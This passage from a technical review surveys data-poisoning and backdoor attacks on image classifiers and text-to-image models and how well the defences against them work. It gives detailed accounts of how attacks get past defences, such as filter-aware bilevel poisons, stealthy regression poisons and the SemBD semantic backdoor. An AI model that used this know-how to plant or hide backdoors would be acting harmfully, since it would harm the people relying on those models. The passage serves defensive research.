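| Metasift | Picks out a clean subset of the data before training | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| BadExpert | Screens inputs for triggers | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Scale-Up | Screens inputs by checking whether predictions survive a change in pixel values | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | Removes outliers in the features | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |

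On MNIST, the easiest dataset, NAD and PDB reduced attack success to roughly 10–18% across BadNets, Blended and WaNet, with clean accuracy of 92–99%. They were still among the best defences on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences failed. NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. I-BAU almost eliminated the backdoor, but also the network's ability to classify clean images. BadExpert preserved accuracy but left most of the backdoor working. PDB and two others didn't finish within ten hours. Only Metasift combined near-zero attack success with normal accuracy, and it did so on all four networks. Yet Metasift had been one of the most destructive defences on CIFAR-100, where it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, so anyone choosing a defence from those results would have rejected the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K.

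These methods may still work on large datasets despite the collapse, because Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's published code and didn't adjust them for the new data. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, but accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. A careful defender might do better with tuning, though that is hard without knowing which attack to expect.

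Some of the poisoning rates also made detection harder for methods that examine one class at a time. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if an attacker poisons at a rate of 1% and mislabels 500 images as a single target class, about half of that class is poisoned. At 5%, the poisons outnumber the clean images by five to one. The proof behind Spectral Signatures requires the poisons to be a minority of the class. Tran and colleagues' 250 poisons were 5% of the class but only about 0.5% of the dataset. This may partly explain why attack success against Spectral Signatures rose from 41% at the lowest rate to 95% at the highest, even though a moderate increase in poison should make the outliers easier to find.

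The defences' results varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced attack success to 1% or less for localised and additive triggers, while clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 70%. Their much higher average attack success rates in the table must therefore come mainly from the harder attacks. Some defences failed even against BadNets, the oldest attack, which still succeeded 93.8% of the time against Incompatibility Clustering, a 2023 method that tries to separate poisons from clean data before training.

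Chance also affects how well a defence works. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half, so a single good result is weak evidence of how a defence will perform next time.

Narcissus was much harder to stop than a localised patch. Without a defence, it succeeded on 47–84% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, depending on the network. AIBD and Metasift suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the most usable compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. The Narcissus trigger is a computed pattern rather than a natural object such as sunglasses, although Abad and colleagues call it "semantically integrated".

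Only the CIFAR-100 results support the contrast between Narcissus and patch triggers. On MNIST and ImageNet-1K, Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence, so those experiments can't show whether any defence stops it. One likely reason for the low success rate on ImageNet-1K is that a single class is only about 0.1% of the data, which limits how much poison the attacker can add without changing labels.

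The detection test produced the same contrast. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten networks and checked whether Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN could identify them. The three methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different types of network, but not successful Narcissus backdoors.

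## What defends against semantic triggers in images?

A semantic trigger is something that a camera might have recorded anyway, such as sunglasses or graffiti on a sign. Two defences from 2025 address these triggers directly. One retrains a suspect network so that images drift less towards the attacker's chosen class. The other compares the suspect network with networks that a trusted party has trained. Both did well in their inventors' experiments, but they need clean data, and their main tests against adaptive attackers did not involve worn objects.

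### Worn objects, expressions and scenery

Many of the published cases come from face recognition. After the reading-glasses attack of 2017, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) showed in *FaceHack* that a facial expression or an image filter could also serve as a trigger. Their network learned to associate a smile filter with an authorised user, and the attacker then applied the filter to get access. Wenger and colleagues (2021) studied wearable objects, including sunglasses and earrings. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* concludes from such studies that physical triggers can be highly effective but depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality. Most papers add the trigger digitally, so they don't account for the difficulty these conditions create for an attacker.

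The trigger can also be part of the scene. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which the triggers included green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. An attacker poisoning the street-sign dataset could likewise photograph stop signs in front of brick walls and label them "speed limit". The attacker would not need to edit any pixels, either in training or afterwards.

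In a composite attack, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020, the trigger is two ordinary things appearing together. A network might misread a stop sign only when both a bicycle and a post box stand next to it. Each object appears without the other in many correctly labelled photographs, so neither would look suspicious to someone checking the data.

### Why patch defences struggle

Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern, so it is poorly suited to finding a sunglasses trigger. Sunglasses cover much of the face, and their shape, colour and angle vary between photographs, so no single set of pixels represents them all. A pattern that had the same effect might need a mask as large as those of the uninfected classes.

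The trigger feature also occurs in clean data. If the street-sign company deleted every photograph with graffiti on the sign, it would lose many good examples and its network would handle graffiti badly. Methods that look for outliers in a network's features might still catch some of the poisoned photographs that are mislabelled. The 2022 survey grid has no test of training data sanitisation on semantic triggers, so it doesn't show whether this works.

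Even a clean network can behave as if it had a backdoor. When Berta and colleagues gave clean networks images from unrelated categories, the networks assigned far more of them to some classes than to others. They call the natural inputs that happen to activate a class "unintended" semantic backdoors. A detector that looks for classes to which inputs are unusually easy to assign could therefore flag a clean network by mistake, and in the extreme case a backdoor may be indistinguishable from a natural feature.

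### Steering images away from the target class

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (PGBD; Venkat Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) works from the trigger's effect inside the network, without trying to find the trigger itself. If graffiti makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sign's activations (its features in a given layer) must have moved from the region for stop signs towards the region for speed limits. The defender can estimate the direction of this movement without seeing a triggered image.

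For each class $c$, the defender runs clean images through the network and averages their activations to get a "prototype" $P_c$. If $P_t$ is the prototype of the attacker's target class, the direction to avoid is

$$V_c = P_t - P_c.$$

PGBD assumes only that poisoned images move roughly toward the target class, whereas some earlier methods assumed that they cluster near it. Venkat Adithya A and colleagues compared $V_c$ with the actual shift of poisoned images and found the two closely aligned in the later layers.

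The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_o + \lambda\,\frac{\nabla L_p \cdot V_c}{\|\nabla L_p\|\,\|V_c\|}, \qquad L_p = \|f(x) - P_c\|^2.$$

Here $L_o$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(x)$ is the activation of image $x$, and $\lambda$ is 10. The gradient of $L_p$ with respect to the activation is $2(f(x) - P_c)$, which points from the class prototype to the image's activation. The extra term is therefore the cosine of the angle between the image's deviation from its own class and the direction of the target class.

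Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stop-sign prototype is at (0, 0) and the speed-limit prototype is at (4, 0). A stop sign at (1, 1) deviates partly towards the speed-limit prototype and has a cosine of 0.71. A stop sign at (−1, 1) deviates by the same distance, but partly away from the speed-limit prototype, and has a cosine of −0.71. Training lowers the loss by moving images from the first kind of position to the second.

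Venkat Adithya A and colleagues built their semantic test from a public collection of 5,559 photographs of 180 celebrities, using ten celebrities in each experiment. The sunglasses were real, while the tattoos and face masks came from Snapchat filters. The table compares PGBD with ordinary fine-tuning and four other repair methods. FT-SAM is a modified form of fine-tuning, and MCL relies on a reconstructed trigger.

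| Defence | Sunglasses: attack success | Sunglasses: clean accuracy | Tattoo: attack success | Tattoo: clean accuracy | Mask: attack success | Mask: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 93.3% | 72.1% | 78.4% | 99.7% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.5% | 98.3% | 31.9% | 92.3% | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| NAD | 40.4% | 70.4% | 18.5% | 84.6% | 0.0% | 28.1% |
| I-BAU | 82.9% | 90.5% | 23.6% | 82.9% | 59.0% | 72.7% |
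| FT-SAM | 26.0% | 89.4% | 9.2% | 92.3% | 48.2% | 75.9% |
| MCL | 38.1% | 33.3% | 2.4% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 21.1% |
| PGBD | 5.0% | 71.7% | 2.4% | 86.5% | 3.3% | 63.5% |

PGBD was the only method that reduced all three attacks to 5% or less. Most of the other methods handled the tattoo trigger best, probably because it came from a single filter and looked much the same on every face, like a patch. The sunglasses and masks varied, and I-BAU hardly affected the sunglasses attack.

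On sunglasses, PGBD reduced clean accuracy by almost 22 percentage points. The summary score that Venkat Adithya A and colleagues use obscures this drop because it averages the share of clean accuracy kept and the share of attack success removed. PGBD scores 0.86 on sunglasses and FT-SAM 0.83, although FT-SAM kept accuracy at 89.4%. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. For a door-entry system, letting in fewer intruders may well matter more than the lost accuracy, but a system that misidentifies over a quarter of ordinary photographs would be hard to use.

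### What PGBD needs to know

The defender needs the network's weights, a small clean sample (about 5% of the training data) and the target class. Venkat Adithya A and colleagues suggest getting the target class from Neural Cleanse, which they consider reliable for this even if the trigger it reconstructs is wrong. That seems optimistic for a trigger as large and variable as sunglasses.

Their alternative is to treat every class in turn as the target. This reduced attack success on the face triggers to between 0.4% and 3.8%, but clean accuracy was 8 to 12 points lower than in the standard version. It also takes longer when there are many classes, since each needs at least one pass through the clean data.

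A third version of PGBD computes the direction $V_c$ from a reconstructed trigger, which tests fairly directly whether reconstruction helps with semantic triggers. The mask attack succeeded 56.7% of the time against this version, compared with 3.3% against standard PGBD. Attack success was low for sunglasses and tattoos, but clean accuracy fell to 59.1% and 48.9%, respectively. Venkat Adithya A and colleagues attribute these poor results to the dependence on trigger reconstruction.

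The sunglasses photographs test PGBD on physical objects, but they include only ten people and don't systematically vary lighting or camera angle. The adaptive test is less relevant here. It used an existing attack that disguises poisons among clean images, with a patch as the trigger, and PGBD reduced the attack's success from 98.1% to 0.3%. That attack targets defences that rely on poisons forming a separate cluster, which PGBD doesn't. An attacker who knew about PGBD might instead train the network to reach the target class by a route away from the line between the two prototypes.

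### Were semantic triggers "previously unsolved"?

Venkat Adithya A and colleagues call semantic triggers "previously unsolved" and write that no earlier defence had been shown on them. The second claim is wrong if the 2022 survey grid is right, because the grid lists nine papers in its semantic row. One of them is the I-BAU paper, whose method they include in their comparison. In their list of contributions, they claim more cautiously that PGBD is the first defence against semantic attacks on their new dataset, which is true but means little because the dataset is new.

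Semantic triggers in images are better described as an unsolved problem than an untested one, because I-BAU has been tested against sunglasses and masks and did poorly. But the comparison included only I-BAU out of the nine defences, so the other eight might have done better. Venkat Adithya A and colleagues also adapted the older methods to the face dataset themselves, and they had less reason to tune those methods carefully than their own new defence.

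K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, is another of the nine. Berta and colleagues state that nobody had evaluated it on semantic backdoors, which also conflicts with the grid. When they tested it on their own backdoors, it did little better than guessing. Part of the disagreement may come from researchers using "semantic" for everything from a pair of glasses to a whole category of unrelated images.

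### Comparing a suspect model with reference models

Berta and colleagues use the term "semantic trigger" in the broadest sense. In their attack, a firm that trains models for customers secretly adds a whole category of unrelated images to one class in the training data. A network for recognising animals and vehicles might learn to classify pictures of fruit as horses. The entire picture is the trigger, so a defence has no separate patch to cut out or reconstruct.

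The defender is a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer. It gives the firm a clean dataset and exact training instructions, receives a finished network and has to decide whether the firm added a backdoor. It can't simply train the same network and compare the weights, since two honest training runs differ through random starting values and the order of the data. The authority therefore proceeds as follows:

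1. Train 14 clean networks and 14 backdoored ones on its own computers, following the same instructions.
2. Choose a set of test images and record each network's raw class scores (logits) on them.
3. For each pair of networks, calculate the cosine distance between their scores on every image. The standard deviation of these distances is the distance between the two networks.
4. Give each network a score equal to its median distance from the clean networks.
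5. Set the threshold that best separates the clean and backdoored reference networks, and check on which side the firm's network falls.

In symbols, the score of a network $\theta$ is

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\, d(\theta, \theta_i),$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the clean reference networks and $d$ is the distance from step 3.

The authority doesn't know which foreign category the firm chose, so it uses other categories for its own backdoored networks. This can still work because a backdoored network often assigns unfamiliar images in general to the poisoned class, not only the kind the attacker added.

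Berta and colleagues measure success by Youden's $J$, the share of backdoored networks caught plus the share of clean networks passed, minus one. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. With 14 networks of each kind, a $J$ of 0.86 means 26 correct decisions out of 28.

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary test images, the method scored 0.86 for normally trained networks and 1.00 when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 0.86 and up to 1.00. A perfect score on 28 networks is still uncertain, with a 95% lower bound of 0.80.

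The older detectors did much worse. K-Arm scored at most 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on Imagenette, presumably because it looks for small triggers. Ex-Ray, designed for composite triggers, reached only 0.21 on Imagenette. SODA, by Sun and colleagues, uses causal analysis to score each class and looks for one that stands out. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.07 for normally trained networks and 0.64 for those with the strongest adversarial training. When all ten classes had backdoors, no class stood out and SODA's score fell to 0.21 or less, while the reference-network method scored 1.00.

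Faces were harder. With 100 identities and an extra person as the backdoor, the best choice of test images gave a score of 0.71, with 24 of 28 decisions correct. Berta and colleagues did not use adversarial training in that experiment, so a better result may be possible.

### A provider who knows about the test

The firm can try to hide its backdoor by imitating a clean network. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training a clean network, then a backdoored copy whose scores on clean images had to stay close to the original's. Ordinary test images then reveal less, because the firm has trained its network to score such images much as a clean network would.

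The authority can respond by generating images from the suspect network itself. It takes a real training image of class $y$ with internal features $h$ and looks for different features that produce the same class:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat h}\big[\gamma\cos(h,\hat h) - p_y(\hat h)\big].$$

The first term penalises similarity to the real image, and $p_y$ is the network's confidence in class $y$. A second network then generates a picture with features close to $h^*$. For a network with the fruit backdoor, the pictures generated for "horse" looked like fruit, so a clean network would score them very differently.

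The most realistic test had 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks, including 15 from adaptive attacks. With 180 reference networks, the generated images gave a score of 0.72, or about 43 correct decisions out of 50, compared with 0.48 for ordinary test images. With 28 reference networks, the generated images averaged 0.68, compared with 0.39. This test is much more demanding than those most defences face, but Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack may exist.

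The authority must know the training data and recipe, and must be sure the data is clean. If somebody had already poisoned the data, the supposedly clean reference networks would have the same backdoor as the suspect network. The method also can't check a model that a firm trained on private data. It takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one network, although the authority can reuse the reference networks as long as the test stays secret. A dishonest firm can still pass by behaving well whenever it suspects a test. None of the experiments involved worn objects or triggers placed in a physical scene.

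### Triggers in the meaning of a prompt

In text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, the trigger can be in the prompt instead of an image. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SemBD, an attack triggered by the prompt's meaning. For example, a request for a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden activates the backdoor however the user words it, and the model draws a scene the attacker chose.

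The attacker edits the model's weights directly, so SemBD is not data poisoning in the strict sense. The edit changes the matrices that pass information from the text to the image. If $W$ is an original matrix and $W'$ the edited one, the attacker minimises, in simplified form,

$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - W c_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|W'r_j - W r_j\|^2.$$

The $c_i$ are numerical representations of 11 paraphrases of the trigger, and $c_{\text{target}}$ represents the prompt for the attacker's scene. The first term makes the model treat the paraphrases like the target prompt. The second term keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on the $r_j$, which are fragments of the trigger, such as the cat without the butterfly.

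The attack succeeded on all 100 new paraphrases that Chen and colleagues tested. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, adding the second term cut the rate at which incomplete triggers activated the backdoor from 78% to 3%. The attack was less precise on the larger SDXL model, where prompts without the subject still activated the backdoor 37.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tried three detectors that examine prompts while the model is in use. NaviT2I measures how individual words affect the early steps of generation. UFID alters the prompt and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously similar. The two versions of T2IShield look for unusually uniform links between words and parts of the picture. The table shows how often each raised an alarm, and includes VillanDiffusion as an example of an older attack that uses fixed trigger words.

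| Model | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield (single prompt) | T2IShield (distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| SemBD, several objects in the target scene | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |
| SemBD, one object in the target scene | 34.0% | 15.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

Three of the four detectors flagged the full attack about as often as they flagged a model without a backdoor, or less often. But T2IShield caught nearly every case when the target scene had only one object, so the attack evades that detector mainly because of what the model draws rather than the semantic trigger. UFID failed on both the full attack and the single-object version.

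These detectors don't need to know the trigger in advance, but they were designed for triggers made of particular words or sentence structures. Chen and colleagues designed SemBD to evade them, so this was an adaptive test. Repairing the model worked little better. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Removing 30% of the weights left the success rate at 97%. Removing half stopped the attack completely, but it also raised the FID score, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, from 23.8 to 47.5.

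## What defends against poisons computed by bilevel optimisation?

In a bilevel attack, the attacker calculates each poison from the effect it will have on the trained model. Researchers have tested filters, voting schemes and trimmed regression against such poisons. Simple filters limit the damage on some datasets, but they fail on others once the attacker includes the filter's rules in the calculation.

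### One optimisation inside another

Cinà and colleagues write the indiscriminate version of the attack as

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\mathcal{V},\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\theta).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the company's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the clean data $\mathcal{D}$ and the poisons $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ together. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker looks for the changes $\delta$, within a permitted set $\Delta$, that give the trained model the highest loss on clean validation examples $\mathcal{V}$. In the targeted version, the outer problem instead combines the loss on the chosen examples with the loss on all the others.

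Suppose the "model" is the mean of ten numbers. Nine are clean (−3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3) and average 0. The attacker supplies the tenth, $x$, which can be anything from −10 to 10. The solution to the inner problem is $\theta^* = x/10$, so the attacker does the most damage with a poison of 10, which moves the mean to 1.

Now suppose the company drops every number farther than 3 from the clean centre. A poison of 10 then has no effect, and the attacker's best choice is 3, which moves the mean to 0.3. The filter has cut the damage by 70%, but it will never catch the poison, because the attacker knows the limit and stays within it.

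### Why the exact gradient is expensive

In this example, the attacker can see that raising $x$ by 1 raises the mean by 0.1. Most models have no such simple solution, so the attacker has to calculate how the trained parameters would respond to a small change in the poison:

$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the poison and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss, a table with one second derivative for each pair of parameters. For the mean, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ per number, $H$ is 10 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives 0.1 again.

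The difficulty is inverting $H$. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the attacker needs a new one whenever the poisons change, because the trained model changes with them. Koh and Liang (2017) avoided building the full matrix by iteratively approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and a single vector, which is all the attacker needs.

Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) used a "back-gradient" method, which runs a limited number of training steps and then traces the poison's effect backwards through them. Suppose the company estimates the mean by starting at 0 and moving half of the remaining distance at each step. After three steps the estimate has covered 87.5% of the distance, so the traced gradient has the right sign but is slightly too small, at 0.0875 instead of 0.1. The attacker gets this gradient without inverting anything. The method assumes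 that the loss is smooth enough to trace backwards. MetaPoison, a later clean-label attack, takes a similar approach.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reverse the order of the calculation, so that the attacker first picks bad "decoy" parameters and then solves for poisons that would make the company learn them. Training stops where the examples' gradients sum to zero, so the poisons must make that sum zero at the decoy parameters. If the attacker wants a mean of 0.3, the nine clean numbers contribute 2.7 to the sum and the poison contributes $0.3 - x$, so $x$ must be 3. To find realistic decoys for a classifier, Koh and colleagues train it on the clean data plus copies of mislabelled test examples.

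The decoy method took 27 seconds to compute poisons that raised a spam filter's error to 17%. An attack based on the inverse Hessian took 286 minutes to do the same, even with a graphics processor. But the decoy method relies on training having a single best solution, as it does for the linear classifiers in these experiments. Training a deep network can lead to many different solutions, and poisons that work with one random starting point may fail with another.

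### Attacks that also change the labels

Biggio and colleagues published the pioneering bilevel attack in 2012, against a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They repeatedly moved mislabelled points in the direction that most increased the classifier's validation error. Later teams extended this approach to methods that select a model's features, and to attackers who have only a substitute for the victim's data or model.

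Muñoz-González and colleagues applied their back-gradient method to neural networks and formulated a targeted version. They optimised the poisons on one set of examples and tested them on another, whereas Koh and Liang tailored their poisons to particular test images. Koh and Liang reduced the computation by taking features from a deep network and training only a support vector machine on them. Cinà and colleagues consider both attacks too computationally demanding for whole deep networks.

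Jagielski and colleagues (2021) broadened the target from a few images to a subpopulation, such as all stop signs photographed in snow. The attacker finds the group by matching features or by clustering, then either flips labels or uses an approximation of the gradient that takes little compute. The attack is faster than a full bilevel attack, but its effectiveness varies between groups.

Subpopulation attacks limit what a defence can do with the training data alone. Suppose the street-sign company has 10,000 photographs, of which 20 show stop signs in snow, and an attacker adds 40 more labelled "speed limit". The poisons are only 0.4% of the dataset but two thirds of the snowy stop signs. Many defences assume that poisons are a minority, which is true of the dataset as a whole but false for this group. Because the wrong label is now more common than the right one in this group, a filter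 that removes unusual examples could easily delete the 20 correctly labelled photographs. To do better, the company needs information from outside the dataset, such as labels checked by a person or trusted photographs of signs in snow.

Researchers have asked whether a small amount of poison can do serious harm in indiscriminate attacks on deep networks. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, report that as little as 1% of poison reduced neural networks to random guessing on CIFAR-10. They avoid the bilevel problem by attacking one training step at a time. At each step, the attacker works out a harmful change to the parameters, then searches for an image that would push training as close to that change as possible.

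This attacker must know the network's current parameters and be able to submit new poisons at every step. That might be possible in some kinds of collaborative training, but not for someone who uploads a single batch of street-sign photographs. The result shows that deep networks aren't inherently immune to small amounts of poison, though it leaves open whether an ordinary contributor could ruin one.

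### Rejecting harmful or distant examples

The survey grid lists six defence papers on dirty-label indiscriminate bilevel attacks. Four of them change the training process, through weighted resampling, voting among models trained on different subsets, differential privacy (which limits the influence of any one example) or the rejection of harmful examples.

In RONI ("reject on negative impact"), the rejection method by Nelson and colleagues, the defender trains one model on a small trusted dataset and another on the same data plus one new example. If the second model is clearly worse, the defender discards the example. This measures harm directly, so it can catch poisons that look normal. However, it requires an extra training run for every example, and an attacker may be able to spread the damage over many poisons that each do too little harm to be rejected. Koh and colleagues also note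 that a company with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. Nobody knows whether a small trusted set is enough for RONI to stop attackers without rejecting good but unusual examples.

Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) used two cheaper filters that need no trusted data. Let $\mu_y$ be the average of the examples labelled $y$, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the averages of the two classes. The sphere filter scores each example by its distance from the centre of its class, and the slab filter counts only movement along the line between the two centres:

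$$s_{\text{sphere}} = \|x-\mu_y\|, \qquad s_{\text{slab}} = \big|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^{\top}(x-\mu_y)\big|.$$

Suppose ordinary emails are centred at (0, 0) and spam at (4, 0). An email labelled as spam at (1, 0) is 3 units from the spam centre in the direction of the ordinary emails, while one at (4, 3) is 3 units to the side. The sphere filter gives both a score of 3, but the slab filter gives them 12 and 0. The slab filter therefore targets the displacement most likely to move the boundary between the classes.

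Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause despite these filters. To do this, they replaced the attacker's real objective with the total training loss, including the loss on the poisons. The attacker then tries to raise the same quantity that the company tries to lower, which turns the bilevel problem into a much easier min–max problem. At small budgets, the limits were reassuringly low for two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (dogs and fish). For Enron emails and IMDB film reviews, the limits were too high to guarantee useful protection.

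At large budgets, even the image datasets were vulnerable. With poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 percentage points. They placed the poisons so that the class centres moved, which made the slab filter ineffective.

### Poisons that pass five filters

Koh and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get past the sphere and slab filters and three others. Of those three, one removes examples that a preliminary model fits badly, another removes those that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data, and the last removes those far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then trained a linear support vector machine on the remaining data.

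The neighbour filter is the easiest to evade, because an attacker can place several copies of a poison in the same spot so that none is isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class support vector machine and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, copies of two distinct poisons, one per class, can be as effective as any more varied set of the same size. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can prevent that by adding a little random noise to each copy. Clustering also tends to defeat the filters based on model fit and patterns of variation, because both adapt to a large enough group of similar examples.

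The attacker adds the sphere and slab filters to the optimisation as constraints and searches for the most harmful examples that pass them, as with the poison of 3 in the mean example. The attack doesn't rely on distorting the filters, because 3% of poison barely moves the class centres.

The table shows the strongest reported attack on each dataset. The attack had to work against any filter the company chose, so the last column gives the error under the most effective filter.

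| Dataset | Poisons added | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | About 124 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 750 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | 54 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | About 390 | 0.7% | Little change |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 1,800 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

These results agree well with the limits that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated. The filters protected MNIST-1-7 and, to a lesser extent, Dogfish, but failed on the two text datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is more vulnerable because it has more features and less clearly separated classes, but they leave the question open. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters, so a defender who tested only against those would have overestimated the filters.

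The attacker in these experiments has unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the company's training method. When the company departed from that method, by using a different loss function or making only a single pass through the data, the filter based on model fit greatly reduced the damage. The other four filters did not benefit in the same way.

The experiments also cast doubt on regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that earlier work had recommended as a defence against label flipping. On Enron, stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the company used the sphere filter. A more restricted model can't fit both the poisons and the clean emails, so it makes more mistakes on the clean ones. However, stronger regularisation sometimes helped the model-fit filter catch poisons.

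A 3% share of poison can add about 20 percentage points of error, but it could add only about 3.1 points on the training data if the company could directly minimise its number of mistakes. Doing so is computationally hard, so a support vector machine minimises a substitute loss that grows without limit as an example moves farther onto the wrong side of the boundary. A few extreme poisons can therefore outweigh many ordinary emails. Koh and colleagues suggest a loss with an upper bound, though they warn that an attacker might then steer training towards a poor solution. They doubt that better outlier detection alone would solve the problem.

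Cinà and colleagues list this as the only adaptive attack on defences against indiscriminate poisoning. It defeats the sphere and slab filters, but its evaluation doesn't include RONI or the defences based on voting, resampling and differential privacy.

### Trimmed regression

Regression models predict a number, such as a house price, so the attacker can change a label by any amount instead of swapping one class for another. The best-known defence is TRIM, from earlier work by Jagielski and colleagues. It fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to them and repeats until the selection stops changing.

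TRIM works well against extreme poisons. In the mean example, if the defender keeps the nine numbers that fit best, TRIM removes a poison of 10 and the mean returns to 0. But if the poison is 3, the mean of all ten numbers is 0.3, and the number farthest from it is −3, which is clean. TRIM removes the −3 and keeps the poison, which raises the mean to 0.67, a larger error than the company would have had with no defence.

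Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same effect on real data. Their attacker maximises

$$\alpha\,L(\mathcal{V},\theta^*) - (1-\alpha)\,R,$$

where $R$ represents the risk of detection and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacker values damage over stealth. The risk depends on how far a poison lies from the regression line fitted to clean data. If that distance is $d$ and the typical error of clean examples is $\sigma$, the risk for a single poison is proportional to $(d^2-\sigma^2)^2$, leaving out regularisation. It is lowest when the poison is exactly as far from the line as a typical clean example. A poison there looks normal but still pulls the line towards itself.

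TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER were tested on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Huber regression gives less weight to large errors, and SEVER removes examples whose gradients stand out. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the stealthiest setting, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all. With $\alpha = 1$, where the attacker ignores stealth, some defences helped only when poisons made up less than about 15% of the data, and did harm above that. Results for neural networks on the loan and heart disease data were broadly similar.

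The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence the company used, so these failures didn't require an attack tailored to each defence. But stealthy poisons also did less damage to the unprotected model, so a defence that made matters worse against them increased an error that was fairly small to begin with. Many of the tests also used large amounts of poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify this with the example of industrial sensors, where one security flaw may let an attacker take over many identical devices.

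Most of these defences also need to know what share of the data is poisoned. A company that guesses too high throws away good data, even if nobody has attacked it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which doesn't need this guess. It fits a regression that estimates its own uncertainty, and uses that uncertainty to decide which examples to reject. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the poisons are stealthy and numerous, but they tested it against attacks they designed themselves.

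### Targeted attacks with wrong labels

The experiments on filters and regression measured general error, so they did not test defences against dirty-label targeted attacks. The survey's grid lists only one defence against these attacks, an outlier detection method by Frederickson and colleagues, and it is unclear whether anyone has added another since 2022. Defences tested on clean-label targeted attacks might also work against dirty-label ones.

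The lack of tests is a concern because targeted attacks are easier to carry out. Koh and colleagues point out that two of their three attacks can be aimed at a chosen target without modification. An attacker who wants to change one prediction needs to alter the model far less than one who wants to raise its error everywhere, so the small shift a filter still allows may be enough.

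## What defends against clean-label attacks on chosen inputs and clean-label backdoors?

An attacker can change the prediction for one chosen photograph without changing any labels. To make the street-sign company's network misread a particular stop sign, the attacker submits photographs of speed-limit signs, correctly labelled "speed limit", with slightly altered pixels. Several filters and training methods stop most such attacks on small images. But few of these defences have been tested against an attacker who knew about them, and most of those that were tested this way worked much less well.

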